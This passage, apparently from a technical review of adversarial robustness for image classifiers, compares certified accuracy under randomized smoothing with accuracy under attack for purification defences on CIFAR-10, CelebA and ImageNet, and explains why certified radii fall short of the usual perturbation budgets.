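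### Certificates beside attack tests

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those that no known attack would find. It therefore holds whether or not the attacker knows the noise map, averages over enough draws or has correct gradients, which were the main doubts about the results for adaptive purifiers. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from a small chance that the vote was misleading, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

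Certified accuracy is often far below accuracy under attack. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best uniform smoothing in the comparison by Sun, Mao and Vechev has a certified accuracy of 57.0%, while Divide and Conquer kept 87.1% accuracy under attack. Because these are different defences, the gap could reflect a more robust purifier, an attack that missed some adversarial images, or a certificate that allows for classifiers much worse than the real one.

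The difference is much larger for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On CIFAR-10, a full 8/255 perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, and the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 in the same comparison was 8.8%. The certificates obtained with masking also fall short of the usual budgets. The CelebA radius of 0.004 is about one brightness level out of 255, and the ImageNet radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level.

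Attack tests on ImageNet usually allow each colour value to change by up to 4/255. Changing every value by that much in an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1. With uniform noise of $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies the prediction only against perturbations of L2 length up to 3.8.
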